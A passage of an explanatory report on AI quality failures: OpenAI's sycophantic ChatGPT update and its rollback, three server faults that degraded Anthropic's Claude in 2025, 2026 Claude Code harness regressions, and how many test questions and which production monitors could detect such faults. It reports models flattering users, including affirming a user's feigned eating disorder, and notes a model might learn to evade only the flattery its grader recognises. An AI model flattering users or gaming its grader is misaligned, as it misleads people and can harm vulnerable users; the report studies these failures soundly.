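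Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert is more sympathetic, noting that new models often feel odd and that a company has perhaps hundreds of measurements to weigh against a tester's unease. But those measurements were far from independent. The offline scores did not cover sycophancy, and sycophantic responses did well in the A/B tests, so the testers had the only useful evidence about it.

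In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Users began complaining right away. By Sunday 27 April, about three days after the rollout began, OpenAI recognised that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so the repair was complete about two days after OpenAI recognised the fault.

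The fault was easy to see. All users got the new version within two days and could compare it with the ChatGPT they had used the week before. They needed no expert knowledge to recognise the flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more serious example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT supplied affirmations that celebrated hunger. Users could post such answers online, where people the chatbot had not flattered could judge them.

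The size of ChatGPT's audience also helped expose the problem. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If only one in 100,000 had complained in public, there would have been 5,000 complaints. A small A/B test produces far fewer, and its overall results can hide them because many mildly pleased users outweigh a few alarmed ones. Users found it much harder to identify the server faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models later in 2025.

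### The version that stayed

A milder form of the problem lasted longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reverted to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG as the default because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The company adjusted GG's system prompt instead, which OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has less effect than further training.

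In March, before HH, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI acknowledged the milder sycophancy about a month after GG's release. More than three months later, on 7 August, it replaced the model with GPT-5, which was less validating.

These dates are less certain than those for HH because they rest on employees' accounts and Altman's remark. Some of the emails may also have predated GG, which would make the problem older. The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show why a milder fault could still matter, although they don't establish how much sycophancy contributed.

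People seem to have noticed the size of the change more than the level of flattery. HH differed sharply from the version before it and drew complaints within hours or days. After the rollback, GG seemed balanced by comparison, although it still flattered people.

### Measurements since the rollback

The *GPT-5 System Card*, which describes tests of the new model, gave the first sycophancy scores in this sequence of models. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paying users. The card has no score for HH, so readers can't tell from it how much of the problem the rollback removed.

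OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but if the same grader supplied both the reward and the test result, the test result is weaker evidence. GPT-5 could then have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognised, much as GPT-4o had learned what earned a thumbs-up. An outside comparison by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Stanford psychiatrists gives some reassurance. It found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though that is not the same as being frank.

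Other companies' models were sycophantic too, and experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem had no easy fix. The Science study covered 11 models from several companies. Lee reports that people judged the user to have acted rightly in 39% of cases, and that the rate for the models' answers was 49 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models' answers supported the writer in 51% of them.

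Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and the bias showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because a model can stop praising its users extravagantly and still select arguments that favour them. Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments about economic decisions across the industry, while OpenAI graded its own models' answers to messages resembling everyday use.

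Their experiment also suggests that a sycophantic adviser does not necessarily make decisions worse. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot, probably because it still gave them useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this effect.

Models are still often sycophantic in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models and found that OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the conversations designed to test for it, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. An instruction to put accuracy first cut these rates to 3.1% and 7.4%. But the same instruction raised failure rates on tests for the opposite fault, paternalism, from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have recorded a large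 improvement and missed the increase in paternalism.

Researchers also have to decide where to measure sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts through their chat apps and through their developer interfaces. One of its tests asks a model to judge a conflict from each side. A model that tells both parties they are in the right is sycophantic, so the researcher doesn't need to know who was at fault. The results differed between the apps and the developer interfaces, so a score from the developer interface may not describe what ChatGPT's users see.

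### What OpenAI promised and what it changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

The GPT-5 card shows that OpenAI did begin to measure sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. Two later cards, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's default models of August 2026, include tests for emotional reliance and mental health but list no evaluation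 under the name of sycophancy among their baseline safety tests. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't use these cards to follow the score from one model to the next.

A newer check addresses a different weakness of the 2025 testing, the gap between test prompts and real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count undesirable answers. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of such answers typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5. But the method replaces only one answer per conversation, so it may miss flattery that builds up over a long exchange, and it can count only what the graders look for. *Can public chat data predict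 real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists the tracked categories, which include emotional reliance but not sycophancy.

There is less evidence on whether OpenAI now lets a warning stop a release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The August 2026 card describes another conflict between tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers complied with policy, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. Tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model. Those tests counted harmful answers directly, so they are much better evidence than the approval ratings of 2025, but OpenAI put off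 investigating why the tests disagreed until after the launch.

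## Three server faults that degraded Claude in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models began to give worse answers because of three faults in the servers and software that run them, rather than a change in training like the one behind the sycophantic ChatGPT update. Anthropic described the faults in detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, and admitted that its checks had missed them. Most of what outsiders know comes from this document, so the explanation of why the checks failed is largely the company's own.

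Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own apps, its developer interface (the Claude API), or two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, so its engineers have to validate each server change on every platform and configuration.

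### Short requests on long-input servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens. In August 2025, Anthropic was raising the window of its Sonnet 4 model from 200,000 tokens to 1 million. The larger window can hold more than 75,000 lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025). Anthropic configured separate servers for these long inputs.

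From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for long inputs. These were ordinary short requests, and they got worse answers there. The postmortem doesn't explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

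Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. On both services, it appeared at about the same time as the longer context window. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025) announced the longer window on 12 August, and Anthropic's count of misrouted requests on Bedrock starts that day. Vertex AI offered it on 26 August, a day before misrouting began there.

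About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This share is much larger than 0.8% because people send many messages. If each new conversation had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who started 45 conversations would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault. At 16% per conversation, someone who started two would have a 29% chance.

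The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing.

### Improbable tokens

For each token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers behind the Claude API. As a result, a speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

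The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, Anthropic's larger models, from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic found the problem in Opus 4.1 quickly. Its first public notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, says that Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours, until 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Anthropic blamed an update to the inference stack, the software that runs a trained model. The notice doesn't mention stray characters, but the models and dates it lists match those in the postmortem, so it probably describes the same fault.

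IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the notice with its timestamps, shows that Anthropic was still removing the update from Opus 4 when it posted the notice on 29 August. That is slightly later than the postmortem's end date for that model. Sonnet 4 kept the faulty setting for five days after Anthropic repaired Opus 4.1.

### The fault that a workaround had hidden

Before picking a token, Claude's software discards the least likely ones, which helps to avoid nonsense. To decide which to keep, it adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token.

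In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. Claude computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA, the compiler for TPUs, may run some steps with more precise 32-bit numbers because the chip handles them faster. For example, probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format and tie, while a 32-bit step ranks the first one higher. Two parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, which sometimes caused the top token to be dropped.

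In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new token-selection code that removed this disagreement. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. But a second fault could produce the same symptom. Sorting a whole vocabulary across many chips is slow, so the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A common method splits the list into groups, takes the most probable token from each and sorts only those. It can miss a fairly probable token that shares a group with a more probable one, but it should never miss the most probable token overall, because that token is always the top one in its group.

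On TPUs, a compiler fault sometimes made this step return completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding the fault, apparently for eight months.

In a made-up example, a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 92%, "the" 3%, "located" 2%, and all other tokens a combined 3%. If "Paris" disappears, the software has to choose among tokens that together had only 8%, so the probability of "the" rises to 37.5%. The model may then recover by writing "the city of Paris". In computer code, one wrong token is more likely to break the program.

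Engineers had trouble reproducing the fault. It occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Its behavior also changed depending on which unrelated operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and found user reports about Opus 3 that matched it. The company never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but removed the new code there too, as a precaution.

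Anthropic then switched from an approximate to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens. Its engineers had learned during the investigation that the exact method was no longer much slower.

### When each fault began and ended

| Fault | Began | Anthropic recognised it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrouting, Sonnet 4** | 5 August | Between late August and 4 September | Fix deployed on 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, but still under way on Bedrock on 17 September |
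| **Improbable tokens, Opus 4.1** | 25 August | By 28 August | 28 August |
| **Improbable tokens, Sonnet 4** | 25 August | By 2 September | 2 September |
| **Missing top token, Haiku 3.5** | 25 or 26 August | By 4 September | 4 or 5 September |
| **Missing top token, Opus 3** | 25 or 26 August | By 12 September | 12 September |

The silent period was therefore about three to four weeks for the misrouting. For the other faults it ranged from at most 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1 to at most 18 days for Opus 3. Most recognition dates are upper limits because Anthropic dates its repairs more precisely than its discoveries. According to the postmortem, the company began investigating in late August. According to a 9 September entry in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, it had opened an incident the week before. Both accounts may be true if an informal inquiry came first.

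The postmortem also gives two dates for the new token-selection code, 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. The later date is more likely, because it appears in the incident log and the postmortem's timeline places the deployments that caused two of the faults "on August 25 and 26".

It was hard to tell when the faults were over. According to the log, Anthropic said on 9 September that it had resolved both the misrouting and the token-selection fault, but three days later it found that the token-selection fault was still affecting Opus 3.

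Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) write in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that the faults remained undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. Both facts are correct, but together they make the failure look worse than it was, because the misrouting affected only around 0.8% of requests for its first 24 days and the peak hour came about four days before the fix. Like the memory fault that Huang and colleagues describe in cloud systems, the misrouting became much easier to notice after it had grown.

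### Why the checks passed

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also make spot checks and release the change to a small canary group first. Anthropic explains only in general terms why these checks missed the faults, but the faults themselves suggest why each check passed.

The company admits that the benchmarks were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that grades the final answer would mark "the city of Paris" as correct. Safety evaluations mainly test for harmful content, and a stray Thai word or a broken line of code is not harmful in that sense. Performance metrics such as speed could look normal because the servers were still responding.

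Spot checks had little chance of finding a fault this rare. If an engineer had sent 50 separate requests while 0.8% were being misrouted, there was a 67% chance that none would have reached a long-input server. Even if one had, the engineer might have mistaken a single weak answer for ordinary variation.

A canary release has the same problem on a larger scale. It is better at exposing faults in the new version itself than faults that appear only in combination with other conditions. The load-balancing change of 29 August was routine and did harm only because of an existing routing error. The compiler fault depended on batch size, so a canary server with different traffic from the other servers might not have triggered it.

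In Google's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, a podcast episode recorded before the faults, Anthropic's head of reliability argued that the quality of a model's final output is the only service target that matters. One of Underwood's examples was a fraud detector that flags every payment and "might as well be down", even though it is running. That failure is obvious within minutes, but a server fault that spoils one answer in 125 is much harder to measure, even for a company that has chosen the right target.

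### What users noticed and what engineers could see

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, so the first outside reports may have come about three weeks before Anthropic recognised the misrouting. But nobody can tell how many of those early complaints were caused by it, and Willison notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an apology from Underwood, who said that Anthropic had already had other problems, with capacity and reliability, through much of July and August.

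By late August, developers were posting examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected Anthropic of secretly limiting the model to save computing power, which the company denies. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that the share of discussion about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1, and that 80% of that discussion was negative. Some posters were angrier about Anthropic's failure to admit the problem than about the problem. The study measures sentiment only on Reddit, so it can't show how many users had received bad answers.

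The complaints showed that something was wrong but not what was causing it. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and they overlapped from 25 August. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. To reproduce a fault, an engineer needs the request that triggered it and Claude's answer. A Reddit complaint that Claude had become stupid included neither, and the engineers could not simply look up the conversation. Anthropic therefore asks users to report bad answers with the thumbs-down button or Claude Code's "/bug" command. The restriction protects people who discuss private matters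 with Claude, so a company that adopts it needs checks that work without reading conversations.

### How many questions a benchmark needs

Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers at random. Four-fifths of the ruined answers would have been right, so the score falls by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 percentage points, from 80% to 79.36%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect such a difference. Miller works at Anthropic and published it nine months before the faults. If the two versions answer separate sets of independent questions, the number for each version is approximately

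*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²,

where *p* is the normal share of correct answers and *δ* is the drop to be detected. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often the operator will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real drop, and is 0.84 for 80%. For the 0.8% fault, this gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0064² ≈ 61,000.

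The drop in score is squared in the formula, so a fault that ruins 20 times as many answers takes 1/400 as many questions to detect. If it ruins 16% of answers, the score falls by 12.8 points and about 150 questions are enough. These figures assume that the scores of the healthy and faulty versions vary equally. Allowing for their different variances raises the requirement to about 62,000 questions for the smaller fault and 182 for the larger one. The figure of 182 is only a rough guide, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this kind of approximation is unreliable below a few hundred questions.

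Assuming that every affected answer is ruined also overstates how easily the benchmark can detect a fault. If Claude recovers in three out of four cases, the drop in score is a quarter as large, and the test needs 16 times as many questions to detect it.

| Requests affected | Affected answers ruined | Fall in the score | Questions for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All | 0.64 points | 61,000 |
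| 0.8% | A quarter | 0.16 points | 980,000 |
| 16% | All | 12.8 points | 150 |
| 16% | A quarter | 3.2 points | 2,450 |

Ordinary benchmarks are much smaller than the first two rows require. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions, enough in one example to detect a 3-point difference. With 1,000 questions per version, a test for the 0.64-point drop would raise an alarm 6% to 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected when nothing is wrong. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations, notes that even a 2-point gap is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

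The questions must also be independent. Several questions about the same passage tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, so a test would need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it first seemed.

An operator can do much better by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed a test of this kind at Amazon. It uses only the questions that one version answers correctly and the other doesn't. Let *b* be the number that only the old version answers correctly and *c* the number that only the new one does. If quality hasn't changed, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either version.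 If *b* is much larger than *c*, that is evidence that the new version is worse.

They applied the test to open models running with various methods of saving memory or computing time. With about 20,000 questions, it flagged a fall of 0.3 percentage points as statistically significant. By their formula, a test of that size would catch a true fall that small about 65% of the time. The test also exposed what looked like a serving fault. One compressed model scored 17.7% against 57.2% for the original, but did much better when they spot-checked it with different serving software.

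Pairing helps more when the model's answers are steadier. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model again, or on different hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores changed. If harmless changes affect 2% of the questions, a paired test needs about 5,000 questions to detect the 0.64-point drop, instead of 61,000. If they affect 20%, as in one of the researchers' experiments with a higher temperature, the test needs about 40,000.

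### Why the evaluation has to run on production servers

All of these calculations assume that the fault affects the evaluation. If Anthropic tests Sonnet 4 on correctly configured servers while the router sends customers to the wrong ones, the expected difference between the two test scores is zero, because both scores come from healthy systems. Adding more questions would not reveal the fault, and would make the company more confident that nothing was wrong.

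Anthropic therefore promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which it says should catch faults like the misrouting. The evaluations will work only if the test questions pass through the same router as customers' requests, are similar in length, and reach servers under normal load. Each question should start a new conversation, because sticky routing would otherwise send a whole series to the same server.

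A production evaluation need not be very expensive. At 2,550 questions a day, it would have collected about 61,000 answers in the 24 days before the misrouting grew. A paired test that needed 5,000 answers would have taken about two days. Checking the results every day requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, so detection would have taken somewhat longer in practice.

The company also promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints, but further changes degraded Claude Code in 2026. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, who noted that there seemed to be no unit tests and complained that Anthropic's answer was just to rely more on evaluations.

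Hearn has a point, because each fault left a trace that software could look for without grading answers. One program could check that no short requests arrive at long-input servers, and another that the most probable token is still on the list after the approximate step. Anthropic did add a test for unexpected characters. In Bajaj's terms, then, the blindness was at least partly incidental. But the compiler fault appeared only with some batch sizes and could change when debugging tools were on, so a unit test run under a single set of conditions might well have missed it. Direct tests also miss faults that nobody has thought of, some of which an evaluation of the final answers can catch.

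Outsiders have developed cheaper ways to monitor a model continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities it gives to possible first tokens of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the provider has changed something. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, this costs 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeating a 100-question benchmark every hour. The researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change.

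Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, reveal these probabilities. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues avoids this problem by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. The researchers checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider had replaced a model with an entirely different one, which its public records confirmed.

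Neither method would probably have caught the misrouting from outside, because both work best when a change affects every request. The 2026 method sends at most 15 requests a day to each service, so if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, there would be an 11% chance that any of a day's 15 reached a long-input server. The researchers suggest that providers could use the 2025 method internally. A provider could then test each group of servers separately, and a fault that affected 0.8% of all requests would show up in every request to the servers responsible. Engineers would still have to judge whether a difference was harmful, since Anthropic had configured the long-input servers differently on purpose.

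## Three changes that degraded Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. This time, the company's models and servers were working normally.

Engineers call this software a harness. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and Claude reads files, edits them and runs tests until it considers the task done. The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness sends it the conversation each time, along with a system prompt, a list of tools and a setting for how much to think. If the harness leaves something out or adds a bad instruction, the same model gives worse answers. The three changes did not affect customers who used their own software to call the model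 through the developer interface.

| Change | In use | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium** | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers and much shorter waits |
| **Bug that erased earlier reasoning on every turn** | 26 March to 10 April | No fault |
| **Instruction to keep answers short** | 16 to 20 April | No fault, until a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop |

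### Lower reasoning effort

Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

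Anthropic tested medium effort and found that it slightly lowered intelligence but greatly reduced waiting on most tasks. It made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. The tests had detected the loss of quality and the company chose to accept it, so this was not a false pass. Anthropic now calls that decision "the wrong tradeoff".

An average can also hide a large loss on difficult work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that medium effort lowers the success rate by 1 percentage point on 90% of tasks and by 11 points on the hardest 10%. The average loss is 2 points, but a developer who works mainly on the hardest tasks sees a loss closer to 11.

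Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people kept the default. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended medium effort on the forum Hacker News as a "sweet spot" for most users. One developer replied that they had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

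### Reasoning erased after an idle hour

Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of each recent conversation, called a cache, so that they only have to process what is new in the next request. They delete the cache after a period of inactivity and must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes Cherny describing an extreme case, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token conversation and uses a significant part of their allowance on one message.

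On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this cost. When a developer returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove Claude's old reasoning once and then keep new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it instead removed reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose a developer comes back from lunch and sends ten more messages. By the tenth, Claude should have had both its edits and its reasoning from the previous nine turns, but it had only the edits and the most recent block of reasoning. If the developer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working, but it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

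The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program as a user would), automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. It lay at the intersection of Claude Code's handling of conversations, the developer interface and the model's extended reasoning. A test that sent a single message after an idle hour would have missed it, because the old reasoning was meant to be gone by then and the fault appeared only on later messages.

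Anthropic calls such idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open after closing dozens more, and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. One heavy user's experience doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that a condition that rarely occurs in testing can be routine for some users.

### Testing a different build

Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of a bug that made Claude Code forgetful, even though staff used the product every day. Some staff were using a build (a version of the software) meant for testing new features, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug. One ran only internally and changed how the company's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they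 tested public builds.

Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. This should help with differences like the message-queue experiment, but the display change shows that using the public build is not always enough. The test also has to reproduce the settings and history of the sessions where users have trouble.

The bug left a trace that engineers could have measured without judging any answers. Removing old reasoning changes the text of a conversation, so the cached copy no longer matches and the servers have to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances faster than expected. A monitor that counted cache misses in resumed sessions, or the blocks of reasoning in each request, might have exposed the bug, so the blindness was what Bajaj calls incidental.

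### Looking for the bug again with a newer model

One of Anthropic's automated checks is Code Review, which sends several AI agents to look for bugs in a pull request (a proposed change to a program). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that the company runs it on nearly every pull request, and that the share receiving substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. That increase doesn't show how many serious bugs the reviews miss.

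After finding the cause of the forgetfulness, Anthropic ran Code Review again on the pull requests responsible. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now adding support for Code Review to read additional repositories.

The result is encouraging, but it concerns one bug, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or false alarms. The engineers also knew which pull requests to examine and which repositories mattered. An ordinary review has to find that context before anyone knows there is a bug. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic analysis which found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

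### A limit on the length of answers

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than Opus 4.6, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more detail, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

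While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop in one of many evaluations could be chance, but a similar result for two models makes that less likely. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It had been written to deal with a habit of Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

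A drop this small is hard to detect, as the calculations for the 2025 server faults showed. Marginlab, an outside tracker, tests Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must be about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, or 2.3 points with 1,400. During the four days the length limit was in use, the tracker would have run about 200 tasks, enough to detect a change of roughly 6 or 7 points. In a January discussion copied by frontpage, a co-author of the SWE-bench benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

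Marginlab runs its tasks in Claude Code, so its results include the effects of the harness. But a larger sample would probably not have revealed the erased reasoning, because benchmark tasks rarely include an hour-long break.

### Seven weeks of complaints

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The changes also affected different people at different times, and between 10 and 16 April none of the three was active.

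The problems caused by the erased reasoning went unnoticed for at most 15 days, and those caused by the length limit for at most 4 days, counting up to the repair. The effort setting doesn't fit this measure well, because Anthropic knew from the start that it reduced quality somewhat. The company took 34 days to reverse its decision that the loss was acceptable.

Anthropic's full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change, as Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the charge that it was not transparent.

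As in 2025, many users suspected that Anthropic was degrading its models to save computing power, and the company denied degrading them on purpose. It did tell Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and two of the changes were meant to make Claude Code faster and more economical. So the dispute is partly about motive, which the technical evidence can't settle.

### Laurenzo's audit

The most detailed outside evidence came from a complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies its author as Stella Laurenzo. She filed it on 2 April and blamed "the Feb updates" in its title, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it in full as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior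 Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

Vanik had Claude analyse his records from 30 January to 1 April, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. In these records, Claude appeared to have stopped studying code before changing it.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Files read per edit** | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| **Edits to files Claude had not recently read** | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
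| **User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls** | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

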